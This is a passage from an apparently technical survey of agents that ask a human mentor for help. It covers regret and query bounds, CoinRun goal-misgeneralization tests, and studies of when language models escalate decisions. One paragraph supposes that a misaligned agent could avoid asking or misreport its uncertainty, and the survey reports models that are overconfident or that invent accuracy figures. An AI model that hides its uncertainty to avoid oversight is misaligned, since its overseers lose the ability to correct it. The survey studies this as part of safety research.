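The first payoff is for the mentor's choice in this case, and the second is for copying what the mentor would do in the other case. Suppose the radiologist ignores a 3 mm spot, and *L* is 0.02 per millimetre. Ignoring a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location then adds at most 0.002 to the risk.

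The assumption rules out sudden jumps in risk where the mentor's choice changes. If the radiologist ignores spots just below 6 mm and orders a biopsy for spots just above, both choices must be almost equally safe at 6 mm. The robot vacuum cleaner near the stairs violates the assumption. If moving forward is safe at 41 cm but sends the robot over the edge at 39 cm, copying the answer from 41 cm when the robot is at 39 cm destroys it.

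Plaut and colleagues reply that such a jump means the inputs are badly encoded. If risk rises abruptly at 3 mm, then spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm are not similar in the way that matters, and a better encoding would place them far apart. The agent doesn't need to know this encoding or the value of *L*, only the distance from a new case to the nearest relevant old one. But whoever supplies the distances has to know roughly where the jumps are, which is much of what the agent was supposed to learn from the mentor.

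### Many small risks

Local generalization alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any algorithm with a sublinear query count, there are problems on which regret grows without limit as *T* grows. If the algorithm makes at most *Q* queries on average, its worst-case regret is at least of order

$$L\sqrt{\frac{T}{Q+1}}.$$

The proof uses inputs drawn uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1, which is cut into equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is right. The right action is perfectly safe. The wrong one is also safe at the edges of the section, but its risk rises steadily towards the middle, as fast as *L* allows. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the right action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization.

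The agent learns nothing about other sections from a query in one section. In sections where it never asks, the agent must guess, and it is wrong about half the time. With *f* sections, a wrong guess adds a risk of *L*/(4*f*) on average.

The adversary has to choose *f* carefully because with more sections, the agent's queries cover a smaller share of them, but each wrong guess is less dangerous. The arithmetic for a million rounds, 1,000 queries and *L* = 1 is as follows.

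| Sections | Share with no query | Average risk of a wrong guess | Regret | Chance of no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 0.00000025 | 0.12 | 88% |
| 31,600 | 97% | 0.000008 | 3.8 | 2% |
| 2,000 | 50% | 0.000125 | 31 | practically 0 |

Plaut and colleagues use $\sqrt{QT}$ sections, as in the second row, which is enough to prove the theorem. The third row is much worse for the agent. It uses twice as many sections as queries, which in general gives regret of about $LT/(32Q)$ and so grows faster than the theorem's bound.

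In this construction the mentor never causes a catastrophe, but an agent whose number of queries grows sublinearly in *T* becomes almost certain to cause one on the worst problem of this kind as *T* grows. The inputs are random and the risks never change, so the difficulty doesn't come from an adversary who reacts to the agent.

It comes from the mentor's policy, which can switch between the two actions thousands of times. No radiologist would switch 2,000 times between ignoring a spot and ordering a biopsy as the spot's size goes from 0 to 30 mm. An obvious remedy is to assume that the mentor's policy is fairly simple.

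A simple policy is not enough either if the agent can't infer the right action from similar cases. Suppose the radiologist orders a biopsy only for spots in one narrow band of sizes, and the wrong choice is always fatal. With 31,600 possible bands, an agent that makes 1,000 queries has at most a 3% chance of finding the right one. About 32 of the million spots fall in that band. An agent that hasn't found the band causes a catastrophe if it ignores one of these spots or orders a biopsy in the wrong band. CAL would avoid this only by asking about every spot until it found the band.

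Local generalization makes such a narrow band almost harmless. Even a spot in the middle of the band is very close to one the radiologist would ignore, so ignoring it can add only a tiny risk. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume both that similar cases are informative and that the mentor's policy is simple.

### A vote and a distance test

The algorithm starts with a set of candidate policies, all with equal weight, and an empty memory of cases. For two actions, each round works as follows:

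1. With a small probability *p*, the agent asks the mentor, whatever the input. It then lowers the weight of every candidate that would have made a different choice.
2. Otherwise, it picks a candidate at random, with probability proportional to its weight. This candidate proposes an action.
3. The agent looks in its memory for the nearest case in which the mentor chose the proposed action. If that case is within a distance δ, the agent takes the action.
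4. If there is no such case, the agent asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores the case.

The weighted vote in the first two steps is a version of Hedge, a standard online learning algorithm that Freund and Schapire published in 1997. Ordinary Hedge receives the right answer in every round, while this version updates its weights only after the random queries.

Suppose δ is 0.5 mm, and the agent's memory contains a 3 mm spot that was ignored and an 8 mm spot that was biopsied. If a candidate proposes ignoring a 3.3 mm spot, the agent does so without asking. If a candidate proposes a biopsy for the same spot, the agent asks, because the closest biopsied spot in its memory differs in size by 4.7 mm. So whether a case counts as familiar depends on the proposed action as well as the input.

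The distance test alone would miss some errors. If the memory contains a 5 mm spot that was ignored and a 5.4 mm spot that was biopsied, either action passes the test for a 5.2 mm spot. An agent without random queries might make the wrong choice every time and never find out. Random queries eventually expose this error, and the agent then shifts weight away from the candidates that make it.

The vote also reduces the number of queries. A candidate that proposes biopsies for 3 mm spots triggers a query each time, even when the memory already contains many 3 mm spots that were ignored. Such queries become rare only once the bad candidates have lost their weight in the vote.

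### Errors times harm

The vote limits how often the agent errs, and the distance test limits the harm of each error. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of errors is at most about $1/p^2$. If the agent errs without asking, the mentor chose the same action in some case within distance δ, so by local generalization the error adds a risk of at most *L*δ. Multiplying the two gives

$$R_T\lesssim\frac{L\,\delta}{p^2},\qquad Q\lesssim pT+\frac1{p^2}+\Big(\frac D\delta\Big)^n,$$

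where *n* is the number of input dimensions and *D* is the greatest distance between any two inputs in the run. The three terms for queries come from the random queries, the wrong proposals that fail the distance test, and the right proposals that fail it. The last term is roughly the number of points that fit into the input space if they must all be at least δ apart.

The designer chooses δ, and the algorithm sets $p=1/\sqrt{\delta^nT}$. Plaut and colleagues choose δ so that

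$$R_T\lesssim T^{-1/(2n+1)},\qquad Q\lesssim T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}.$$

Regret goes to zero and the query count is sublinear, as required. For one dimension and a million rounds, δ is 0.0001 of the input range and *p* is 0.1. The agent makes about 100 errors, each with an added risk of at most 0.0001 (for *L* = 1), so the regret is about 0.01. It makes about 100,000 random queries and only about 10,000 from the distance test.

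A designer who wants less risk can choose a smaller δ. In one dimension, a δ of 0.00001 reduces the regret to about 0.0001, but the agent then makes about 416,000 queries.

The agent's behaviour depends on the mentor's choices and not on the payoffs, which it never sees. The same run therefore satisfies the bound for every kind of catastrophe to which local generalization applies, such as missed cancers and fatal biopsies, even if nobody tells the agent which kind to avoid.

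### What more dimensions do to the query count

A radiologist also considers a spot's density, shape and position, and the patient's age, each of which adds a dimension. The next table gives the values of the two formulas for a million rounds, with *L* = 1 and inputs at most a distance of 1 apart.

| Dimensions | Distance limit δ | Errors | Regret | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
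| 2 | 0.004 | 16 | 0.06 | 250,000 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 3.5 | 0.28 | 530,000 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 1.9 | 0.52 | 720,000 |

With ten dimensions, the agent asks the mentor about 72% of the spots and still has a regret of about 0.5, which guarantees only about 60% of the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe. It makes fewer errors than in one dimension, but each could do far more harm, because the most similar case in its memory may be quite different from the current one. A smaller δ would limit the harm, but the memory would then have too many distinct places in the input space to cover.

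With this choice of δ, the regret is about $p^2$ in any number of dimensions, so a regret of 0.01 always goes with asking in about 10% of rounds. But the run must last about $10^{4n+2}$ rounds before such a low rate is possible, which is a million rounds in one dimension, ten billion in two and $10^{42}$ in ten.

Even these figures are optimistic. If the ten measurements can vary independently between 0 and 1, the greatest distance is $\sqrt{10}$ instead of 1, which multiplies the last term of the query bound by 100,000. The regret bound also includes log *T* and the VC dimension of the candidate policies. If each policy orders a biopsy only when the size falls within a single interval, the VC dimension is 2, and these two factors raise the one-dimensional regret bound from 0.01 to about 0.28. With more than two actions, the agent runs a separate copy of the algorithm for each action, so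 both bounds grow in proportion to the number of actions.

The hull rule for help-desk questions has the same difficulty with high dimensions. When each input has 1,024 numbers, as in the E5 embeddings, the agent asks for help in 99.7% of a million rounds, according to the formula for *Q*.

### A cheaper rule for one dimension

If the only input is the size of the spot, much simpler rules work. For a single cutoff and random sizes, the hull rule needs about 53 queries in a million rounds and makes no errors. But it relies on random sizes, so an adversary can defeat it with the binary search from the help-desk model.

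Plaut and colleagues give a second algorithm that withstands this attack. It divides the range of sizes into *g* equal buckets, asks the expert once in each bucket and reuses the answer for later inputs there. After *T*/*g* rounds in a bucket, it splits the bucket in half and asks again in each half when an input arrives there.

With *g* = 10,000 and a million rounds, the agent handles at most 100 inputs in a bucket before splitting it. Only a bucket that contains a cutoff can cause errors. With *L* = 1, each error adds at most 0.0001 of risk, so such a bucket adds at most 0.01 to the regret. After the split, only one half contains the cutoff, and it adds at most 0.005. Each further split halves this bound again, so the total for one cutoff stays below 0.02.

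The adversary can still make the agent err as often as before, but the errors have to be closer and closer to the cutoff, where local generalization makes the two actions almost equally safe. Without the splits, the adversary could put nearly all the inputs in one bucket, where almost a million errors could add up to a regret of about 100.

The query count is at most 5*g*, or 50,000, when the range has length 1. This bound includes all constants, unlike the figure of 100,000 for the main algorithm. Plaut and colleagues use the bucket rule to show that asking a mentor can make some problems solvable that are impossible in standard online learning, where the learner sees the right answer in every round but every error counts fully. They don't present the rule as practical.

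### Telling which cases are unfamiliar

Everything so far assumes that the agent can measure distances exactly. In a later research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut calls this unrealistic and suggests that future theory should allow for noise. In practice, an agent would probably have to use a novelty detector, a program that estimates whether an input is unlike the training data. Researchers have studied such detectors extensively, but mostly for image classification.

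Plaut describes a test in CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. During training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent collects it about 95% of the time. When the experimenters move the coin elsewhere, the agent jumps past it and runs to the right-hand wall, because it has learned to reach the wall rather than the coin.

The experimenters then let the agent ask for help from a mentor, who played the rest of the level. The more sophisticated novelty detectors did no better than asking at the start of randomly chosen levels. Plaut suggests that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than these detectors usually have to find. In the theory's terms, the detectors treated the new levels as close to the old ones, although the right actions were different.

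Two simple rules did best. One had the agent ask for help when its most likely action had a low probability. The other had it ask with a fixed probability at every step, so it was more likely to have received help the longer it went without finding the coin.

Plaut points out that the second rule works only because running to the wall is harmless in CoinRun, so the agent can safely ask late. If the wall were deadly, help would often come after the catastrophe. The experiment doesn't directly test the algorithm of Plaut and colleagues, but it casts doubt on the easiest way to implement its distance test.

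### Which policies the agent considers

The main algorithm must be given a set of candidate policies that includes the mentor's. The set may be infinite, but it must be learnable in one of two standard senses.

The first requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force a good learner to make when one candidate is exactly right. Under this condition, the adversary may choose the inputs freely. A single cutoff on a continuous scale fails the condition because a binary search for the exact cutoff never ends.

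The second requires only a finite VC dimension, which a cutoff does have, but also limits the adversary. No small region of the input space may receive, on average, more than 1/σ times the share of inputs proportional to its size. If σ = 0.1, an interval that covers 1% of the sizes can receive at most 10% of the spots, so the adversary can't put all of them next to the cutoff. The bucket rule shows that a cutoff doesn't need this limit, but it is an open question whether the same is true of every set with a finite VC dimension.

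The algorithm handles an infinite set of policies by replacing it with a finite one that contains a close match for every policy. For the policies with a single biopsy interval, the proof allows up to 170 billion candidates in a run of a million rounds. The agent would have to update all their weights after every random query. Plaut and colleagues avoided Bayesian methods because these are often too slow to compute, but their own algorithm has much the same problem. They hope to speed it up with existing techniques from standard online learning.

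### What the mentor has to be like

The proof assumes the mentor's policy is fixed, so the radiologist has to give the same answer whenever the same spot appears. It doesn't cover a hospital that changes its guidelines during the run or has two radiologists who disagree. If the guidelines changed, the agent would keep relying on stored cases that no longer reflect what the mentor would do.

Each of the mentor's choices must also have at least some minimum chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the regret bound grows as this minimum falls. But even an agent with no regret is only as safe as its mentor. A radiologist with a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe per case has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through a million cases without one. Plaut and colleagues argue that if no mentor for an application is almost always safe, perhaps nobody should use AI for it.

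Another objection is that people can't supervise large numbers of agents. At a query rate of 10%, one radiologist could supervise ten agents that each work at a radiologist's pace. At 72%, the rate in the table for ten dimensions, one radiologist could not keep up with even two. Plaut replies that we should not deploy agents for high-stakes uses unless we can at least partly supervise them, but concedes that commercial pressure may lead companies to deploy them anyway.

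The agent also needs an answer before it acts. An X-ray can usually wait an hour for a radiologist, but a self-driving car may need help in less than a second. Plaut suggests that the agent behave cautiously until help arrives, for example by doing nothing, and acknowledges that the framework "falls apart" if there is no mentor at all.

An agent with goals of its own might also avoid asking, or misreport its uncertainty. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent probably would, but intends the approach as part of training, not as a way to catch an agent that is already misaligned. An agent unsure of its true objective has a reason to ask, because it can learn more about that objective from the answer. The theorem does not depend on such incentives, because the algorithm asks whenever its rule requires it. A neural network that learned to behave like the algorithm would not be guaranteed to do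 the same.

A radiologist who orders a biopsy for every spot might rarely miss a cancer, but would put many healthy patients through a needless procedure. In the catastrophe model, the agent incurs no penalty for this as long as the biopsies are not fatal. Plaut and colleagues extend the approach to agents that also have to earn reward in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

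## Earning reward where errors are irreversible

In the catastrophe model, a Mars rover that never moves can count as perfectly safe, even though it never collects a rock sample. In *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025) proved that any algorithm with the catastrophe guarantee also earns nearly as much reward as its expert in an MDP, even if the MDP has traps. The final version, published in 2026 as *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, builds the whole algorithm from ordinary online learning in three steps.

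In each round, the rover observes its state as a list of *n* numbers. It then acts alone or asks mission control, which picks the action before the rover moves. The rover earns a reward between 0 and 1 each round. Nobody ever resets the rover, and the number of states has no limit.

Regret is the expert's expected total reward minus the agent's, when both start in the same state. A rover stuck in a crater is therefore compared with an expert who avoided it.

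### Learning from a sample of the answers

Standard online learning algorithms receive the right answer after every prediction. To use one with fewer answers, the agent queries the expert in each round with probability *k*/*T*, so it makes about *k* queries over *T* rounds. It runs the algorithm only on the rounds in which it queries.

The agent decides at random whether to ask, so the rounds with a query are a fair sample of all rounds. If the standard algorithm makes at most *R*(*k*) errors in *k* rounds, the agent makes on average at most

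$$\frac{T}{k}\,R(k)$$

errors over the whole run. Suppose an algorithm makes at most three errors when it sees every answer. With 10,000 queries in a million rounds, the agent makes at most about 300.

General-purpose algorithms guarantee only that the agent makes at most about $\sqrt T$ errors in $T$ rounds, which is too many here. With 1,000 errors in a million rounds, each error would have to add a risk well below 0.001 for the total to be small. The agent could ensure this only by treating any state more than 0.001 from those it has seen as unfamiliar. In two dimensions, about a million states are at least that far apart, as many as there are rounds.

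Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the expert's policy is among the agent's candidate policies. A good algorithm then makes at most *d* errors if the candidates have Littlestone dimension *d*. If they only have VC dimension *d*, it makes about $d\log T+1/\sigma$ errors, where σ again limits how heavily the inputs can concentrate in a small region.

### Adding the distance test

The next step adds the catastrophe model's rule that the agent also asks the expert when no stored answer from a similar state supports the action it is about to take.

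The agent keeps two separate records of the expert's answers. The learning algorithm uses only the answers to random queries, and the distance test uses only the answers from unfamiliar states. This wastes some information, but it keeps the learning algorithm's sample random, so the algorithm's error bound still applies.

If ε is the distance limit, each error still adds a risk of at most *L*ε. But the agent now makes only about *T*/*k* errors, ignoring the factors for *d* and σ, while the earlier bound was (*T*/*k*)². In one dimension with *L* = 1 and a million rounds, the agent can ask at random 1% of the time and set ε to 0.0001. It then makes about 100 errors, for a catastrophe regret of 0.01, and about 20,000 queries. The earlier bound required about 110,000 queries for the same regret.

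### Two ways to lose reward

Going from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward is the last step, and it changes only the analysis. Suppose the rover starts on a ridge, where it earns nothing. Driving east takes it to a plain, and driving west takes it into a crater it can't leave. On the plain, drilling earns 1 per round and taking photos earns 0.9. Mission control would drive east and then drill, which earns 100 over 101 rounds.

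Let $s_t$ and $a_t$ be the agent's state and action, π the expert's policy and $s^m_t$ the state the expert would have reached. Plaut and colleagues split the regret as

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\sum_t\big[r(s^m_t,\pi(s^m_t))-r(s_t,\pi(s_t))\big]}_{\text{loss from states}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\sum_t\big[r(s_t,\pi(s_t))-r(s_t,a_t)\big]}_{\text{loss from actions}}.$$

The loss from actions compares the agent's choices with the expert's in the states the agent visits. The loss from states is the rest of the regret, which comes from the agent being in worse states than the expert.

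| What the rover does | Reward | Loss from states | Loss from actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives east, but takes photos in 20 rounds | 98 | 0 | 2 |
| Drives west | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Waits on the ridge | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Driving west causes no loss from actions, because neither direction earns anything immediately. Each term counts only immediate rewards, so the long-term harm of the wrong turn appears as a loss from states.

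### Why the same algorithm also earns reward

The agent loses reward from its actions only in rounds where it errs, and it loses at most 1 in each, so its total loss from actions is at most the number of errors.

The proof bounds the loss from states by defining catastrophe as failing to reach the plain. It can do this because the catastrophe guarantee covers every kind of catastrophe to which local generalization applies. Waiting on the ridge is then just as catastrophic as driving into the crater, and an algorithm with the guarantee has at most a small probability of doing either.

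More generally, take any set of states and call it a catastrophe to land outside it. The agent's chance of being in that set can fall behind the expert's only when the agent acts differently, and the catastrophe regret *R* limits the sum of these shortfalls over the run. In any round, the agent's chance of being in the set is therefore at most *R* below the expert's. Since a round earns at most 1, this costs at most *R* per round, so

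$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)\le \text{errors}+T\,R.$$

Because of the factor of *T*, the total catastrophe regret has to go to zero. If it stayed at 0.1, the bound would allow the agent to lose a tenth of the available reward no matter how long it ran.

The proof is pessimistic because it treats any difference in location as a possible loss of the full reward. A rover that reached an equally good plain by a different route would lose no reward.

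### The final rates

Plaut and colleagues set $k=T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ and $\varepsilon=T^{-1/(n+1)}$. Up to constants, their final theorem gives

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)\lesssim L\,T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\Big(d\log T+\frac1\sigma\Big),\qquad Q\lesssim T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\Big(d+\frac1\sigma+D^n\Big),$$

where *D* is the greatest distance between any two states the agent visits, and $D^n$ stands for its average over runs. If the candidates have finite Littlestone dimension, the 1/σ terms disappear. Both bounds are sublinear, and the authors believe this is the first such guarantee for general MDPs with traps.

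The next table gives the main terms for a million rounds, with *L* = 1 and without the factors in brackets.

| | One dimension | Ten dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Distance limit ε | 0.001 | 0.28 |
| Errors | 32 | 1.9 |
| Catastrophe regret | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| Queries | 31,600 | 534,000 |
| Regret in reward | 31,600 | 534,000 |

In one dimension, the agent asks about 3% of the time and loses at most about 3% of the reward. In ten dimensions, both figures are 53%, and the distance test could add as many as 285,000 queries even if *D* is 1. Both figures fall to 10% only after about $10^{22}$ rounds.

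The factors in brackets make the bounds much weaker. With a VC dimension of 2, $d\log T$ is about 28, which raises the one-dimensional regret bound to about 870,000 out of a possible 1,000,000. Plaut and colleagues describe the rates as "only barely sublinear" when *n* is large. They suggest giving the agent an initial dataset so it wouldn't have to cover the whole space with queries.

### The run length has to be known

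The agent needs to know *T* to set *k* and ε. Plaut and colleagues state that a standard doubling trick removes this requirement. The agent would plan for a short run, then for one twice as long, and so on.

This works when regret only has to be sublinear, but it seems to fail when errors are irreversible. If the rover has a 1% chance of falling into the crater during its first thousand rounds, it loses about 1% of all later reward on average, however careful it becomes, so its regret is linear.

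The bounds show the same problem. In one dimension, if the first phase lasts 1,000 rounds, the phases' bounds on catastrophe regret add up to about 0.9 over a million rounds. An agent that knew the run length in advance would have a bound of 0.03. A longer first phase would reduce the total, but the total wouldn't go to zero as the run continued. A designer who wants the guarantee should therefore choose the run length before deployment.

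### Two earlier results for finite worlds

*Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard et al., 2019) uses a different kind of query, in which the learner specifies a policy and receives a roll-out, a record of what happens when someone follows that policy. For a large class of MDPs with traps, regret grows like $\sqrt T$ and the learner needs only about $\log T$ steps of roll-outs. Over a million rounds, these main terms are 1,000 and 14, far below the figures in the table.

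But this regret bound includes a factor for how bad an action can be, and Plaut and colleagues point out that this factor makes the bound linear in the worst case. Someone must also be able to test the learner's policy without causing the harm it is meant to avoid, perhaps in a good simulator. Mission control, by contrast, only needs to know what it would do itself.

Kosoy's agent can outperform its expert, whereas Plaut and colleagues' agent is only guaranteed to match its expert, because it learns from answers and ignores its own rewards. If mission control always takes photos on the plain, the rover will learn to take photos too, earning 0.9 per round and never learning that drilling earns 1. Kosoy's agent could learn to drill, provided mission control drills occasionally.

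Kosoy assumes a finite number of states and hypotheses, while Plaut and colleagues require only the set of actions to be finite. They also object that Kosoy's bound depends on the discount factor and doesn't describe how regret changes over time. This difference seems smaller than their objection suggests, because both algorithms use settings chosen for a particular horizon, and both bounds show that the fraction of reward lost shrinks as that horizon gets longer.

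### What similar states have to share

The theorem needs a stronger form of local generalization than the catastrophe model did. It is no longer enough that copying an answer from a nearby state is almost as safe as the expert's own choice. The two actions must also lead to almost the same distribution of next states:

$$\big\|P(s,\pi(s))-P(s,\pi(s'))\big\|_{TV}\le L\,\|s-s'\|,$$

where *P*(*s*, *a*) is the distribution of the next state and the left-hand side is the largest difference in the probability of landing in any set of states.

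Suppose mission control steers the rover left around a rock from one spot and right from a spot one centimetre away, and both routes are equally good. With *L* = 1 per metre, the assumption is that the two actions differ by at most one percentage point in their chance of reaching any region. But steering left almost always takes the rover to the left side of the rock and steering right almost never does, so this harmless choice violates the assumption.

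Plaut and colleagues again reply that a richer encoding would satisfy the assumption, but that encoding would have to place the two spots far apart, though they are almost the same place. The agent also still needs exact distances, which the authors compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations.

Randomness in the rover's movements helps meet the other conditions. If the candidates have only a finite VC dimension, the distribution of the next state has to be spread out, which generally rules out continuous worlds where each action has one exact result. Those worlds require a finite Littlestone dimension, which even the class of single-cutoff rules lacks.

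As in the catastrophe model, the agent has to keep a weight for every policy on a very long list. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and they don't test it.

### Recognising an unfamiliar situation

Experiments have examined the narrower problem of whether a trained agent can tell when it needs help. The agents don't learn from the expert's answers, so the experiments can't show whether queries become rarer over time.

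In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on levels of the game CoinRun where the coin was always at the right-hand wall, so the agent learned to run to the wall. They trained a second agent, as the expert, on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 such levels and could request the expert's action at any step.

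The researchers tried having the agent ask for help based on five signs of doubt in its action probabilities, such as a low probability for its preferred action. All five worked better than playing without help. But the agent mostly asked after it had reached the wall, and rarely when it came to the coin. Asking at random steps worked significantly better for the same amount of help. A novelty detector applied to the agent's internal features did about as well as random asking.

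Asking when the preferred action had a low probability did better in the CoinRun test that Plaut describes. This may be because the expert there played the rest of the level, so a request at the wall could still lead to the coin.

Trinh and colleagues also trained two asking rules on the changed levels, which a deployed agent couldn't do. With the rule that used the screen as input, the agent asked for help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. With the rule that used only the agent's internal features, it asked in 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it. Under this second rule, the agent asked mostly near ledges, where the coin often was.

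This suggests that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all. The agent could succeed during training without detecting it. A distance test based on those features would classify a moved coin as familiar, however carefully a designer set the threshold.

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, ran a much larger comparison on 19 tasks, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot manipulation. The agent masters a set of training tasks alone and has access to the expert only at test time, on changed tasks. At every step, it decides whether it or the expert has control. Each step under the expert's control reduces the agent's reward by a fraction of what an expert earns in an average step, and the agent is scored across a range of these fractions.

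The agent has to choose its asking rule without access to the expert or the test tasks. The researchers therefore simulate the test on the training tasks. A weaker agent, trained on only a few of these tasks, stands in for the learner, and the fully trained agent stands in for the expert. The agent then uses the asking rule that scored best in the simulation for the real test. To decide how weak the weaker agent should be, the designer needs to know roughly how badly the real agent will do on the test tasks.

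None of the 23 methods was best on more than three tasks. Asking at random, with a probability chosen in rehearsal, beat more sophisticated methods on several tasks. Simple confidence scores clearly beat the novelty detector on ten.

All these methods fell well short of what was possible on many tasks. When Danesh and colleagues replaced the rehearsal with each rule's actual test score, results barely improved on most tasks. When they instead added candidate rules trained on the test tasks with the expert, results improved substantially on 10 of the 19 tasks. On many tasks, no threshold on a single confidence score gives a good strategy, so better rules would help more than better tuning.

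The results may overstate how well the rehearsal method works, because the researchers excluded tasks where they couldn't make the weaker agent match the real agent's performance. In addition, the experts were programs, available at every step for a fixed penalty.

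## Language-model agents that choose between acting and asking

The CoinRun agents did not learn from the help they received, and neither do most agents built on large language models. A language-model agent reads a request, makes a plan and carries it out with software tools such as a file system or an email account. It can ask a person to make a decision, and the answer affects the current task but, in most of these systems, does not change how the agent acts in later tasks or how often it asks.

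Learners with query bounds, such as CAL and SABRE, ask less and less because each answer settles future cases. In contrast, a language-model agent that escalates 10% of its tasks this month will probably escalate about 10% of similar tasks next year, so its query count grows linearly with the number of tasks. Most research on these agents therefore examines whether they escalate the right individual decisions.

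### A prediction, then a decision

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models from four families on choices that people had already made. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would rate higher. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the recorded human choice.

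Each test had two turns. In the first, the model made a prediction from the case and a hint, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. In the second, it saw its prediction and chose to implement it or escalate. The hints came from a decision tree (a simple statistical model) and let the researchers control how reliable a prediction was likely to be.

All the models escalated less often when the hint was more reliable, but some escalated far more often overall than others. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates to find its implicit threshold *p*, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. By the threshold rule, *p* is the right threshold when an error is 1/(1 − *p*) times as bad as an escalation. The last column below gives this ratio for each model.

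| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio it would suit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

If a model's threshold is over 100%, the fitted line implies that it would escalate more than half the time even if its prediction were certain to be right. Model size does not explain the order, since the larger Qwen model is more cautious than the smaller one, but the larger GPT-5 model is less cautious than the smaller one.

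The prompt did not mention costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But a company that replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano would act as if errors had become five times as costly, probably without knowing it.

### What the models' confidence looks like from outside

The researchers then removed the hint, so the escalation rate depended on the model's own estimate of its accuracy. If a model escalates 30% of cases both without a hint and with a hint that is 85% reliable, the method puts the model's self-estimate at 85%.

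By this measure, 201 of 304 combinations of a model and a type of case (66%) were overconfident. The models' average estimates of their own accuracy ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini looks well calibrated on average, with an estimate of 80% and an accuracy of 78%, only because its errors cancel out. Its estimate was 38 percentage points too low on one type of loan application and 27 points too high on one type of Wikipedia comment.

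The models' confidence was largely unrelated to their tendency to escalate. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate but was among the models most inclined to escalate.

The method doesn't elicit probabilities from a model, so it relies on the assumption that the model applies the same threshold with and without a hint. If a missing hint makes a model hesitate for some other reason, that hesitation is recorded as low confidence. The 66% is good evidence that models escalate too little for their accuracy, relative to their own behaviour with hints, but weaker evidence about any internal estimate.

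### Teaching a model the cost of an error

If an error costs four times as much as an escalation, the agent should escalate whenever its accuracy is below 75%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured how often two models chose correctly by this standard, using each model's accuracy on the type of case in question.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost ratio stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
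| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen needed both changes. With reasoning alone, it predicted more accurately but escalated less, and the two effects cancelled out. The runs with reasoning used 50 cases per condition instead of 250, so the exact sizes of these gains are uncertain.

Fine-tuning worked even better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers showing how to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result exceeds 1. With the original wording, the trained model made the right choice in 100% of cases for six cost ratios from 2 to 50. It did equally well on the film data, which it had not seen in training.

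Without the hint, the model's score fell to about 84%. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%.

Even a score of 84% is not evidence that the model knows how accurate it is. A program that assumed 80% accuracy in every case would act at a cost ratio of 2 (2 × 0.2 = 0.4) and at 4 (4 × 0.2 = 0.8), and escalate at 8 or more. It would nearly always be right at the extreme ratios, where the exact accuracy hardly matters. The exact accuracy matters a great deal at a ratio of 4, where the fine-tuned model scored only 48% to 68%, about chance or slightly better.

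So the training taught the model the useful skill of applying a rule to a number, but not how to tell its good predictions from its bad ones. Even with the hint, the number describes how reliable a decision tree is on similar cases, and the model's own prediction may differ from the tree's. A company using this method has to supply an accuracy figure for each type of case, perhaps from a log of past decisions that people have checked. The learners in earlier sections collect that kind of data through their queries.

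### Handing over halfway through

In the two-turn test, the model is asked about escalation only after it has an answer. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) studies an agent that can stop partway through a task and hand it to a stronger model. The mathematics would be the same if the expert were a person.

Let *b* be the current probability that the agent's finished answer will be right, and *q* the probability that the expert's will be. Each remaining step costs κ, a handover costs γ and a wrong answer costs *L*. With *T* − *t* steps left, finishing alone costs $(T-t)\kappa+(1-b)L$ on average and handing over costs $\gamma+(1-q)L$. Handing over is therefore cheaper when

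$$b<q-\frac{\gamma}{L}+\frac{(T-t)\kappa}{L}.$$

With a perfect expert and no steps left, the threshold is the same as the clinic's. A fallible expert lowers it. If γ is 0.15 and *L* is 1, the final threshold is 0.85 with a perfect expert and 0.75 with one who is right 90% of the time.

The formula compares only handing over now with never handing over, but the agent can also take one more step and then decide. Shaikh treats the choice of when to hand over as an optimal-stopping problem and solves it backwards from the last step.

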